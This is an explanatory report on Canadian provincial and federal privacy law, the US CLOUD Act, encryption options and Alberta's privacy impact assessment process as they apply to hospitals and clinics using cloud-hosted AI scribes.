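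Section 17 of Quebec's private-sector act, in force since September 2023, applies to private firms. Before communicating personal information outside Quebec, a firm must consider how sensitive the information is, what the recipient will use it for, what protections will apply, including contractual ones, and what legal framework exists in the destination. The firm may send the information only if this assessment establishes that the information would be adequately protected, and a written agreement must reflect the results. The section also applies when a firm hires someone outside Quebec to collect, use or keep information on its behalf, so it covers cloud inference performed outside the province.

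Quebec's section goes further than Alberta's regulation, which requires a good contract. A Quebec firm must conclude that the information will be adequately protected, and a good contract is not enough if the law of the destination would defeat it. The original bill demanded protection equivalent to Quebec's own and would have had the government publish a list of jurisdictions that met the standard. Legislators weakened the standard to "adequate" and dropped the list, so each firm now has to judge foreign legal systems for itself. A two-doctor clinic is poorly placed to assess US surveillance law and will probably rely on its vendor's analysis. Errors can be expensive, because serious violations of the private-sector act carry fines of up to $25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

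Hospitals and other care providers in Quebec come under a separate statute, Law 5, which took effect in July 2024 and also calls for an assessment before health information leaves the province. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) describes the law as governing how every health and social services body handles the information it holds. The province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can inspect these bodies, and they must publish their governance policies. The paper mainly covers patients' right under the law to an explanation of automated decisions, and it counts Quebec among the most demanding jurisdictions in the world on data protection.

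A Gatineau hospital that stores patient data across the river in Ottawa is sending it outside Quebec, so it has to do the assessment. The assessment should be easier for Ontario than for a foreign country because Ontario's legal system is familiar. The requirement gives vendors a reason to host in Quebec. Heidi, an AI scribe company, stores its Canadian users' patient data on cloud infrastructure in Quebec. This helps Quebec customers with storage, but for Alberta customers the data is outside their province, so section 8(4) applies.

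### Ontario: use or disclosure

Under section 50 of Ontario's PHIPA, a custodian may disclose personal health information collected in Ontario to a person outside the province only on one of the listed grounds. These include the patient's consent and permission elsewhere in the Act. A custodian may also disclose information if doing so is reasonably necessary for the administration of payment, or for the patient's care, though in the case of care the patient can expressly tell the custodian not to. No ground refers to transcription, note-writing or software.

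A hospital that uses a cloud model often does not need a ground for disclosure, because it may not be disclosing the information. Under section 6 of PHIPA, a custodian that gives information to its agent is using the information, not disclosing it. An agent acts for the custodian, with its authorisation and for the custodian's purposes rather than its own. The definition does not depend on whether the agent is an employee or where it is located. If the scribe company qualifies as an agent, a hospital that sends it a transcript is in the same legal position as a doctor who hands a chart to a medical secretary, even if the company's servers are in Virginia.

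A vendor may also be what Ontario lawyers call an electronic service provider, which supplies the technology a custodian uses to handle information but is not the custodian's agent. The regulation under PHIPA forbids such a provider to disclose the information, or to use it except as necessary to provide the service. The practical result is similar, and section 50 is unlikely to be an obstacle as long as the vendor works only for the hospital.

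The argument fails when the vendor has purposes of its own. If the contract lets the company train its next model on the transcripts, the company is no longer acting only for the hospital. For that purpose, it looks like a recipient, and the hospital has made a disclosure that needs a legal ground. If the company is in California, that ground must satisfy section 50. This problem can arise with the consumer version of a chatbot, whose terms often let the company use conversations for its own development. So whether an Ontario location rule applies can depend on the vendor's contract as well as on where the data goes.

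Ontario's privacy commissioner took a similar approach to location outside health care. In 2012 the office investigated the Ministry of Natural Resources, which had hired an American company to run its hunting and fishing licence system and stored licence holders' information in the United States. The commissioner found that Ontario's public-sector act did not prohibit this, then examined whether the ministry had taken reasonable measures, chiefly through its contract, to protect the information. The decision does not bind anyone under PHIPA, and patient charts are far more sensitive than fishing licence records. Still, the same regulator was considering the same kind of arrangement, and emphasized control over the information.

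A hospital that relies on the agent argument remains fully responsible for what the vendor does. PHIPA requires a custodian to take reasonable steps to protect information in its custody or control, and which steps are reasonable may depend on where the information is sent. Ontario therefore permits foreign processing but, unlike Alberta, does not specify what the agreement must say about it. N49 Labs observes that Ontario organisations often meet the requirements through risk assessments and contractual controls.

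### The remaining provinces and territories

New Brunswick and Newfoundland and Labrador each have a health privacy statute that limits when a custodian may disclose information to someone outside the province. Their approach resembles Ontario's, and a hospital's first question is likewise whether the vendor receives the information for itself or handles it on the hospital's behalf. Neither province has a general ban like the one Nova Scotia has kept, but a hospital should have counsel read the disclosure provisions before relying on the distinction between these vendor roles.

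Manitoba and Saskatchewan place duties on custodians and the companies they hire, with no separate rules for foreign storage. Prince Edward Island, Yukon and the Northwest Territories have their own health information statutes. Nunavut has none and relies on its general public-sector act. In these smaller jurisdictions, the health department or a single health authority often chooses software for nearly everyone, so its purchasing terms may determine where data is stored before a clinic has to consult the statute.

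### Federal law and Bill C-36

The federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, matters more to private clinics and scribe companies than to public hospitals, because hospitals' care of patients is usually not a commercial activity. PIPEDA does not restrict where information is stored or processed. Under its accountability principle, an organisation remains responsible for information it transfers to another company for processing, and must use contractual or other means to provide a comparable level of protection. Alberta Health Services reminds companies that this responsibility applies to each outsourcing arrangement separately.

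The federal privacy commissioner's 2009 guidelines on cross-border processing treat a transfer for processing as a use of the information, not a disclosure, so an organisation does not need fresh consent. The organisation should tell people that their information may go to another country, where courts and authorities could obtain it. The distinction between use and disclosure is also very important in Ontario. In April 2019, after investigating a data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the commissioner's office announced that transfers for processing were disclosures and did require consent. Businesses objected strongly, and by September the office had returned to the 2009 position, pending a change in the law by Parliament.

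The federal government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would replace the part of PIPEDA that governs private firms with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, according to the law firm Blaney McMurtry's summary, *Bill C-36* (2026). The previous attempt at reform, Bill C-27, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Under section 57 of the new bill, an organisation would have to complete a privacy impact assessment and put prescribed mitigation measures in place before transferring or disclosing personal information outside Canada (Baker McKenzie). DLA Piper (2026) calls this an explicit requirement and links its framing to the government's increased emphasis on data sovereignty, although Bill C-27 had also addressed international transfers.

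The bill would add a conditional location rule to federal law, which now has none. The rule would cover both transfers and disclosures, so companies could not avoid the assessment by arguing that their vendor merely processes information for them. The word "prescribed" leaves the content of the measures to later regulations, so it is not yet known how burdensome they will be. Quebec's test is whether the destination offers adequate protection, while the federal duty, as the two firms describe it, is to assess the risks and reduce them. The federal duty would also apply only when information leaves Canada, so a transfer from Calgary to Toronto would not trigger it.

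The bill would let individuals sue for damages once the regulatory process had established a violation. DLA Piper notes that they would have two years from learning of the decision to sue. If that right extends to section 57, a scribe company that skipped the assessment could face both a penalty and claims from the patients in its transcripts.

Bill C-36 had reached only first reading when Osler listed it in June, and Blaney McMurtry still described it as a proposal in September. PIPEDA remains the law in the meantime. Even if the bill passes unchanged, it would not replace the HIA or PHIPA for hospitals. In health care, it would mainly affect vendors and clinics that fall under federal law. The vendors would probably pass the cost and paperwork of an assessment on to hospitals in every province.

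### Residency terms in policies and contracts

When hospital staff are told that patient data must stay in Canada, the requirement often comes from a policy or a purchasing term. Such requirements can be stricter than the statute, and they can exclude a vendor just as a statute can. A hospital's board can waive the hospital's own policy, but not section 8(4). If a vendor breaks a residency clause, the hospital has a claim under the contract, but that does not necessarily mean anyone has broken privacy law.

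A policy of the Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, directs departments to identify and evaluate computing facilities in Canada as a "principal delivery option" for sensitive information at the Protected B level or above, which generally includes medical records. This makes Canadian hosting the normal choice but not the only lawful one. The policy would apply to federally run care but not to provincial hospitals.

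Alberta Health Services "generally recommended" that technology developers keep their data operations in Canada, although it stated that collecting, processing, transferring and storing data outside the country is not prohibited. The advice page still refers to a public-sector act that the province has since replaced, but the current law does not prohibit these activities either.

Trade law gives governments a reason to put residency requirements in purchasing terms instead of general legislation. Chapter 19 of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement forbids a country to make businesses locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of operating there. The chapter does not apply to government procurement or to information that a government holds or that someone processes on its behalf. A provincial health authority can therefore require Canadian servers in a tender with little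 risk of a trade dispute. A statute that required them of every private clinic and software company would be easier to challenge. This may be one reason British Columbia and Nova Scotia aimed their bans at public bodies and their contractors, although both provinces passed them long before the agreement existed.

Many residency clauses are too vague. OpenAI's Canadian region, which covers storage but not inference, could satisfy a tender that asks for "data residency in Canada". A hospital that wants the model to run in Canada has to require that explicitly, and has to deal separately with backups, abuse-monitoring logs and remote access by support staff. British Columbia's legislators addressed part of this problem in 2004 by covering where information was accessed as well as where it was stored.

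Vendors have adapted to these terms as much as to the statutes. Heidi tells Canadian practices that hosting in Quebec helps them judge whether the product fits their "internal policies and provincial expectations". This is accurate and more careful than the common marketing claim that Canadian hosting makes a product compliant. An Alberta doctor who uses a Canadian-hosted scribe without a written agreement has probably broken the regulation, while one whose scribe runs in Oregon under an agreement with all five elements may well have satisfied it, provided the rest of the HIA's requirements are met.

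When a privacy office rejects a tool because of where it runs, asking which section of the law applies is the quickest way to find out what kind of rule is involved. In Halifax, the office can cite a section, at least until April 2027. In Calgary, Montreal and Toronto, the section will set out a list of conditions. If the office cites a procurement template or a policy manual instead, the hospital made the rule and can decide whether to keep it.

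## Whether storage in Canada keeps data out of foreign reach

Storing patient data in Canada does not protect it from a US court order if a company under the court's jurisdiction can retrieve it. Many Canadian hospitals and scribe vendors rely on American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of March 2018 makes explicit that such companies must produce data they control when ordered to, wherever they store it.

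### How a US order reaches a server in Canada

The CLOUD Act grew out of a drug investigation. A US judge approved a warrant for a Microsoft customer's data, but Microsoft refused to hand over what it stored in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court was due to settle the question when Congress passed the act, and in April 2018 the Court ruled that the new law had made the case moot.

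The amendment to the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a provider to disclose a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

The Act covers companies that let users send and receive messages, and companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. A cloud company that stores a clinic's notes fits the second description. A company that runs a language model for paying customers probably does too, because inference is a form of processing. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines for its own staff is not selling processing to the public.

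The company must also fall under US jurisdiction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a foreign company can do so if it has enough contact with the United States, and a court is more likely to find jurisdiction the more the company has directed its business there. A Canadian-owned scribe company that sells to clinics in Ohio could therefore receive a US warrant.

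Investigators need a warrant from an independent judge to get the content of an account. They must swear to facts showing probable cause that a crime occurred and that the account contains evidence of it, and the warrant must describe what they may search and seize. This rules out a demand for every patient record in Alberta. However, a scribe company may send many clinics' transcripts through a single account with its model vendor, so the privacy of patients unconnected to the crime would depend on how narrowly the judge drew the warrant.

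The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out. The Justice Department relies on the explanation attached to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, under which a company controls data if it can freely produce it from within the country that issued the order. If Microsoft staff in Washington State can retrieve a file stored in Toronto, the file's location makes no difference. A contract clause that says the clinic owns the data makes no difference either, because the test does not depend on ownership. Whether an American parent controls data that its Canadian subsidiary holds depends on the facts.

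The design of a cloud service can matter more than the location of its data centres. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, compares clouds that split data across countries, clouds that keep it in one country and clouds that give control to a separate trustee. It concludes that the same US legal powers lead to notably different results in each.

A provider that receives a warrant can ask investigators to go to the customer instead. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should seek data from the customer where practical, unless this would compromise the investigation. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a May 2023 department policy also requires prosecutors who know evidence is abroad to get approval from the department's Office of International Affairs before compelling a US provider to produce it.

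The provider can also object in court. DIA's *Přehled U.S. CLOUD Act a U.S. FISA Act a zpřístupňování zákaznických dat* (2026), an overview from a Czech government agency, describes two grounds. The provider can argue that the order falls outside the Stored Communications Act, or that obeying it would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a motion for the second argument, but a provider can use it only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Canada has no such agreement, so a provider invoking Ontario's PHIPA must rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which the judge weighs the interests of both countries. The judge may give PHIPA's restrictions some weight and still enforce the warrant.

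The U.S. Justice Department lists Canada among the countries that, like the United States, claim authority to compel disclosure of data stored abroad.

### What a Canada–US agreement would change

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to providers in the other. The United Kingdom and Australia already have agreements with the United States. Canada has been negotiating one since 2022, but *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026) reports that none existed in August 2026.

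US law often forbids US providers to give evidence directly to Canadian police. The police generally ask the US government for it instead, under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which takes roughly three to six months. A data-access agreement between Canada and the United States would lift such prohibitions in both countries for investigations of serious crime. It would not by itself give either country jurisdiction over a company, and it could not require a provider to decrypt data.

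An agreement would have both drawbacks and benefits for Canadian hospitals. A US provider with servers in Montreal could no longer cite Canadian law as a reason to refuse an order that the agreement covered. An agreement may also extend to real-time communications, which matters for language models because a service that retains nothing has a readable transcript only while the model is working on it. However, ICCLR (2022), a criminal law reform institute in Vancouver, expects that US orders under an agreement could not concern Canadian citizens, so a person's nationality and residence would matter more than the data's location. The Justice Department confirms that a partner country may negotiate such a limit, but adds that the United States could still use ordinary warrants outside the agreement, so the limit would protect less than it first appears. Providers would probably also gain the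 special motion that they now lack for Canadian law.

Khoo and Robertson's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) warns that US police could demand personal data directly from any communications or computing provider in Canada with some ties to the United States. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) recommends suspending the Canada-US negotiations, arguing that an agreement would let US authorities obtain Canadian data under legal standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada. The federal privacy commissioner's office was more favourable in 2022, saying that a deal with explicit safeguards would be an improvement because US authorities could already compel disclosure, according to The Canadian Press' *Cautious optimism from privacy czar on CLOUD Act* (2022).

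Both sides cite the British experience. By October 2024, UK authorities had sent 20,142 orders to US providers under the UK-US agreement. Salgado, formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, sees this as proof of how useful an agreement is, while the Balsillie report cites it as proof of large-scale surveillance. The United States sent far fewer orders to UK providers, so the figure is a reasonable guide to how Canadian police might use an agreement but a poor one to how often the FBI would request Canadian medical records.

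Canada's Bill C-22, on "lawful access", complicates the talks. It would let the government require electronic service providers to build surveillance capabilities and retain metadata (records such as who sent a communication and when). Members of the US Congress warned in May 2026 that the bill could prevent the agreement, while Kate Robertson, in Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026), sees it as a step towards one. The House of Commons has passed the bill, but it is not yet law. A Senate committee sent it back to the full Senate on 25 November with 11 amendments, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026). The committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to metadata that providers already collect. If the bill passes in this form and its broad definition of a provider covers AI vendors, a scribe company that promises to keep nothing could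 have to keep records of who connected and when.

### The case for Canadian control

The best-known argument for protecting health data from American access comes from a March 2025 newspaper article by Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, and Kumanan Wilson, a physician and researcher (Geist, 2025). They pointed out that some of the largest suppliers of electronic medical records, including Epic, Cerner and Meditech, are based in the United States. They feared that the US government might demand Canadian records on a national security pretext and that the companies might be unable to refuse. They proposed a legal requirement to keep health data in Canada, with encryption and penalties in the short term and Canadian-controlled cloud services as the end goal.

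That July, the two authors and Mari Teitelbaum published a commentary in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that added an economic argument (summarised in Geist, *Ensuring the Sovereignty and Security of Canadian Health Data*, 2025). They argued that public health insurance gives Canada records on whole populations, which are valuable for developing health AI. Wilson told CP24 (*Stored in Canada, owned in the US*, 2025) that this makes Canadian data more valuable than American data, and that Canadian companies should be the ones to build on it.

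Others apply the argument to the whole computing industry. According to the Balsillie report, over 80 per cent of Canadian cloud services depend on foreign infrastructure. It cites Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 as confirmation that American companies cannot promise to keep foreign data beyond the reach of US legal process. Genome BC's *Stored in Canada isn't enough* makes the same argument about provincial record systems, which can be fully centralised, as Alberta's largely is, and still depend on platforms that foreign companies control.

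This position is right about the law, because no contract can exempt an American company from a valid US warrant. It is weaker in treating every American supplier alike. Epic sells record software, and if a hospital runs that software on its own servers, a warrant addressed to Epic may produce little. The economic argument also concerns a different risk, because a US prosecutor cannot use a CLOUD Act warrant to collect training data for American companies. A vendor that trains its models on Canadian transcripts will most likely do so because a contract allows it, and a Canadian vendor with the same contract could do the same.

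People disagree about government access because they differ in how much they trust the American government to obey legal limits. Geist and Wilson worry about a government that invents a pretext, and probable cause rules reassure only people who expect that government to follow them.

### The case against, and what the figures show

Wilson concedes that US companies dominate the market because they are good at what they do. In Research Money's *Leveraging Canada's rich health data to benefit Canadians and the economy*, he describes leaving US-owned servers as something to achieve "at some point". A hospital that insisted on Canadian ownership today would have to give up OpenAI's own service. It would need a Canadian host with the processors to run another model, and staff to secure and update it. That would leave less money for defending against ransomware, which can shut down a hospital even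 if no foreign government ever seeks its data. Salgado adds that localisation rules and similar mandates can make user data more vulnerable to criminals and hostile governments.

Opponents' best evidence is that US authorities rarely obtain the data of foreign organisations. Microsoft publishes half-yearly figures on how many police requests it receives for enterprise customers' data, and on how many non-US enterprise customers had content stored outside the United States that Microsoft gave to US law enforcement.

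| Period | Enterprise requests worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US police |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 |

That makes 14 customers in two years. Microsoft places two of them in the European Union or its free-trade area and does not name the countries of the other 12, so some could be Canadian. A hospital would normally run a language model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. From July 2024 to December 2025, Microsoft disclosed Azure content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer once, and a hacker had created that material. AWS reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States.

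These numbers make it unlikely that US police routinely read Canadian hospital files, but the numbers are incomplete. Microsoft gives its figure as 0.008 per cent of all demands, which makes the share look smaller because most demands concern consumer accounts. "Enterprise" generally means a customer with more than 50 paid seats, so a six-person clinic on Microsoft 365 may not be counted. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 US demands for consumer data, and 115 of the warrants sought content stored abroad. A physician who keeps patient notes in a personal account therefore has more reason to worry than a hospital does. Microsoft reports US national security orders separately, so the enterprise table does not include the demands that Geist and Wilson fear most. The two companies' figures also leave out demands sent to a scribe company or to OpenAI.

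Even when a Canadian-owned company stores records on Canadian servers, US investigators can ask Canada for them under the mutual legal assistance treaty. A Canadian judge would then review the request under Canadian law. Many people want data sovereignty to secure that review, and it is a more realistic goal than keeping foreign police out altogether.

### What encryption can and cannot hide

Geist and co-authors recommend encryption, and cloud vendors offer it as their main answer to the CLOUD Act. AWS argues that it can hand over only what it can technically read, that customers can hold keys AWS cannot use, and that the Act gives police no new power to make a company decrypt data. This is a good answer for stored records. If a hospital alone holds the key to its archive of notes, a warrant served on the cloud company produces unreadable data, and investigators have to approach the hospital.

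Encryption works much less well for a language model. The model turns words and fragments of words into numbers, then calculates which words should follow. Good encryption makes text look random, so the model can't process it in that form. The text therefore has to be decrypted wherever the model runs, which is usually on the vendor's machines. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations directly on encrypted data, but it is so much slower than ordinary computing that clinical AI products work on unencrypted text.

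Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in a sealed area of the hardware, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending a transcript, the hospital's software can request a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running inside, and release the decryption key only if it is the expected program. The transcript is still in plain text within the sealed area, but the cloud company's staff cannot see it.

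AWS uses a related design, the Nitro System, for the computers it rents out, and says that even its own operators cannot access a customer's work on them. NCC Group, an independent security company, validated the design, and AWS has written the commitment into its service terms. This helps a hospital that installs its own model on a rented machine. In a ready-made model service, the vendor's software handles the transcript, so the hospital has to ask whether the same isolation applies.

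The hospital also has to trust the company that built the system, which is the same company that would receive the order. A government that cannot get the data may demand a change to the system instead. In early 2025, for example, the British government reportedly ordered Apple in secret to create a way into encrypted iCloud data.

The effect of each arrangement is easiest to see by asking what a US warrant would get from the cloud company.

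| Arrangement | What the warrant could produce |
|---|---|
| Notes stored in Canada by a US company that holds the keys | Readable notes |
| The same notes, with keys that only the hospital holds | Unreadable notes and account records |
| Inference with no retention | Account records, and any cached data not yet deleted |
| Inference under confidential computing | Account records, if the isolation works as designed |
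| Notes held by a Canadian company with no US business | Probably nothing, so investigators would have to use the treaty |

A scribe company that keeps finished notes in its own database can also receive an order to disclose them, whatever protections its cloud supplier uses. Hospitals that negotiate over encryption keys should therefore ask whether the scribe company has a copy of the keys.

### What governments and commissioners have done

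No law in force in Canada requires hospitals to use a Canadian-owned cloud. The provincial rules, including Nova Scotia's ban, govern where data goes and on what terms, so a US company with servers in Canada can satisfy them. Genome BC notes that federal policy now treats residency, sovereignty and security as separate matters. This distinction helps anyone writing a tender, because a vendor can no longer answer a question about sovereignty by saying where its servers are.

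The federal government has done more through spending than through legislation. Its November 2025 budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI computing under Canadian control, although the money was not specifically for health care. Hospitals would benefit only if someone used that computing capacity to build a clinical service that met provincial privacy law.

The cross-border assessment in Bill C-36, the proposed federal privacy law, would not stop an American company from storing data in Canada, and might not apply to a vendor that did so. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, add that approved codes or certifications could count alongside contracts towards reducing the risk, and that organisations would have to disclose interprovincial or international transfers with foreseeable privacy implications. Geist estimates that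 the bill will not take effect until about 2030, as cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

Privacy commissioners have discussed the problem without adopting a common rule. At their annual meeting in Banff, Geist urged the federal, provincial and territorial regulators to consider whether privacy law or other Canadian laws should require data to be stored in Canada. The Western Standard described foreign storage of health data as a key topic at the meeting but reported no decision on it.

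### What would show how large the risk is

Neither side can currently cite a public count of foreign demands for Canadian health records. Vendors could provide one by breaking down their reports on government demands by country and sector, and by including small customers. Scribe companies and model vendors would also have to publish figures, since they hold the transcripts. Nova Scotia's 2006 Act requires public bodies and their service providers to tell the Minister of Justice when they receive a foreign demand for personal information. That duty will end when the province repeals the Act in 2027. Hospitals elsewhere could write a similar duty into their contracts, though a US secrecy order might prevent a vendor from complying.

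Some of the uncertainty is legal. A US ruling on whether a company "controls" data that only its customer can decrypt would be better evidence of how well customer-held keys protect data than any vendor's assurance. A ruling on a warrant for records protected by PHIPA or Alberta's HIA would show how much weight American judges give those statutes. If Canada and the US ever sign an agreement, its text would settle whether US orders under it could target Canadians and whether they could be used to obtain a conversation while a model was still processing it.

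## The privacy impact assessment

A clinic has to document where its transcripts will go and which courts could demand them. It does this in a privacy impact assessment (PIA), an analysis of how a new system collects, uses and discloses personal information and how its owner will reduce the risks. Of the four largest provinces, Alberta requires the most, because custodians there must send every assessment to the privacy commissioner. The HIA has required PIAs since 2001, and Sibbald puts the number of assessments since then in the tens of thousands.

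Section 64 of the HIA applies to any new information system or administrative practice that involves identifiable health information, and to changes in existing ones. OIPC of Alberta's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner issues guidance on AI scribe* (2025) confirms that custodians must submit a PIA for any AI scribe they use. The guidance the office issued the same day, 3 September 2025, sets out what that PIA should cover. Its steps also suit other cloud language models that handle charts, but a clinic that wants a general chatbot must first decide which uses to assess.

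### Writing the assessment

Suppose three family doctors in Calgary want to use an AI scribe that sends transcripts to a model vendor in the United States. If they share one system and one set of policies, they can file a single PIA, according to the OIPC of Alberta's FAQ, *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIAs)*. Each doctor must sign it and remains individually accountable.

The doctors start by describing the project. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta released AI scribe* (2025) summarises the technical details the commissioner's office expects vendors to supply. These details include the tool's architecture and training data, where it runs, how it connects to the medical record, how accurate it is, and what it logs and keeps.

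The description also has to justify the recording. *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), by the law firm BLG, explains that the HIA lets a custodian collect health information only when the law authorises it, even if the patient would agree to more. Recording a whole visit must be essential to care or another permitted purpose, and saving time is not enough. BLG does not expect commissioners to challenge the use of scribes, but it advises clinics to document their reasons. Evidence that the tool produces more complete notes would help, and the clinic could gather some from staged visits, since a trial on real patients would itself need a PIA.

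Next, the doctors draw a diagram of where the information goes. In its instructions for public bodies, OIPC of Alberta's *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), the office distinguishes this from a network diagram, which shows servers and firewalls, and from a chart of the steps in a task. An information flow diagram has an arrow for each piece of information that passes from one organisation to another. The clinic can then give the legal authority for each arrow, for example:

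| Flow | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to clinic | Recorded conversation | HIA, s. 20, if necessary for care |
| Clinic to scribe company | Audio and transcript | HIA, s. 66, under an information manager agreement |
| Scribe company to US model vendor | Transcript | The same agreement, if it allows subcontracting, plus the out-of-province agreement under s. 8(4) of the regulation |
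| Scribe company to clinic | Draft note | HIA, s. 27, for providing care |
| Clinic to specialist | Referral letter | HIA, s. 35, for continuing treatment |
| Scribe company to its own developers | Transcripts for training | None, so the contract must forbid it |

A vendor's standard terms may allow the flow in the last row even if the clinic never intended it, so the doctors need to read the terms before they finish the diagram. Section 58 of the HIA limits each flow to the information essential for its purpose. If the model can draft a note without the patient's name and health number, the software should not send them.

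The doctors then list the risks and a safeguard for each. The commissioner's list of cloud risks for public bodies is a useful starting point for clinics too. It includes weak separation between customers who share servers, a provider going bankrupt while holding the data, and a provider training its own models on the data. It also includes US government access under the CLOUD Act, so the doctors should record what they concluded about foreign orders.

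For AI systems, the office adds the risks of fabricated output, unrepresentative training data, tampering with inputs and poor logging. BLG notes that Alberta's commissioner is also concerned about session mixing, in which one patient's information ends up in another's note. Safeguards have to fit the risk. For example, requiring the doctor to check each note before signing it might catch a fabricated drug allergy, which encryption would not.

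If the scribe also suggests diagnoses, BLG recommends an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines problems such as bias. Alberta's public bodies already need one for automated systems. The province's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) is developing its own assessment tool and meanwhile refers them to industry standards. In the OIPC's *Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner raises concerns regarding amendments* (2025), Commissioner Diane McLeod objected that Bill 11 let custodians use health information in automated decision-making without giving patients matching rights. A clinic can use its PIA to explain how patients could question the software's output.

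Finally, the doctors attach their policies and deal with the vendor agreement. Section 63 requires every custodian to have policies for complying with the Act, according to the Government of Alberta's *HIA Fact Sheet* (2026) on privacy management programs. In *AI Scribes in your practice*, Paauwe and Wagoner (2025) warned on behalf of the commissioner's office that the policies a clinic wrote for its electronic record system may not be enough for an AI scribe.

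The PIA must also set out the relevant parts of the information manager agreement, according to the Government of Alberta's *HIA Fact Sheet* (2026) on PIAs. Doctors may attach the full agreement, and should have it ready in case the reviewer asks for it. They must sign it themselves, because an agreement signed only by a clinic manager who is not a custodian is invalid under the HIA.

### Filing and the commissioner's reply

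The doctors email the PIA to the commissioner's office with a signed cover letter. A consultant may write the PIA but may not sign for the doctors. Each information system needs its own PIA, but a clinic that has already filed one for its record system can cite that PIA's file number for any policies that have not changed.

When custodians ask whether they must wait for the review, the office answers that section 64 requires them to submit the assessment before launch. It encourages those with high-risk systems to consult it early in the project. The clinic may therefore switch on the scribe once it has filed, but filing does not mean anyone has approved the tool.

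Until 1 October 2024, the commissioner's office accepted, conditionally accepted or did not accept each PIA. It now reviews the document and sends a closing letter, with comments and recommendations where needed. The custodian must say by a given date whether it accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the office may publish the response in its online registry. The office's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Process Update* (OIPC of Alberta, 2026) explains that the change fits the HIA better, since the Act authorises the commissioner to "review and comment". A rising number of submissions had also made the old process unsustainable.

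Some vendors still tell clinics they have an "accepted" PIA. At best, that is an assessment from before October 2024, and it never covered the clinic's own use of the product.

In its 2026–29 business plan, the OIPC of Alberta describes three levels of PIA review, based on risk. Staff review Level 1 and Level 2 files as submitted and close incomplete ones with an explanation. For Level 3, the highest risk, they ask questions before making recommendations. The plan does not assign AI scribes to a level, but the office expects novel systems to receive more comments than familiar ones.

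If the office closes an incomplete file, it asks the custodian to consider resubmitting. A clinic that had already launched its scribe would then be using it without an adequate assessment. It is doubtful that a deficient submission satisfies section 64, so its doctors would be wise to stop using the tool until they refile.

### Vendors' security policies

The vendor controls much of a scribe's security, and a small clinic can do little more than repeat what the vendor tells it. The June 2026 amendments are meant to solve this problem. Sibbald reports that information managers, such as scribe companies, can submit their own information security policies to the commissioner for review and comment. A policy must address the privacy, security and confidentiality risks, explain what the system does and describe its safeguards.

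The new route is optional for vendors, and the custodian must still file. The route could save work if many clinics can refer to one reviewed policy instead of each describing the same encryption. Each clinic would still have to cover what the vendor cannot know, such as who has an account, where staff leave the tablet and when they stop the recording.

### How assessments go wrong

Clinics may be tempted to copy the vendor's privacy impact assessment (PIA). Canada Health Infoway (2025), a federally funded digital health organisation, runs an AI scribe program that gives primary care clinicians free one-year licences. It promised a standard PIA template for Alberta clinics and vendors in the program. It also published *AI Scribe Limiting Collection of Health Information (Alberta)* (2026), which gives instructions for complying with the HIA.

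A shared template like this can help a clinic describe the product, but not the clinic itself. Infoway assessed its vendors for privacy and security before choosing them, but Paauwe and Wagoner pointed out in September 2025 that the commissioner's office had reviewed none of the program's products.

The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta's *Privacy Impact Assessment PIA FAQs* notes that the commissioner's registry already lists PIAs from several custodians for the record systems physiotherapists commonly use. A custodian adopting one of these systems must still prepare its own PIA, because the assessment also covers that custodian's policies and procedures.

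The Scribeberry assessment names the company as custodian, so doctors who copied and filed it would be assigning their own legal role to the company. Moloo's cover letter also describes a service already operating across Canada and the United States, whereas a clinic has to file before it starts.

Some vendors instead offer a general statement that they comply with HIPAA or PIPEDA. Brightsquid's *AI Scribes in Alberta* warns that such statements do not show compliance with the HIA. Brightsquid sells privacy services to clinics, so it has an interest in their seeking help, but the point is sound because neither HIPAA nor PIPEDA requires the agreements that Alberta does.

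Assessments can also leave out subcontractors. A diagram that ends at the scribe company omits the model vendor, the cloud host and any network company that decrypts the request in transit. If an assessment doesn't give a location, as Moloo's doesn't for the language model step, the clinic can end up without the out-of-province agreement it needs. For each arrow in the diagram, the doctors should ask who owns the computer that reads the text and where it is.

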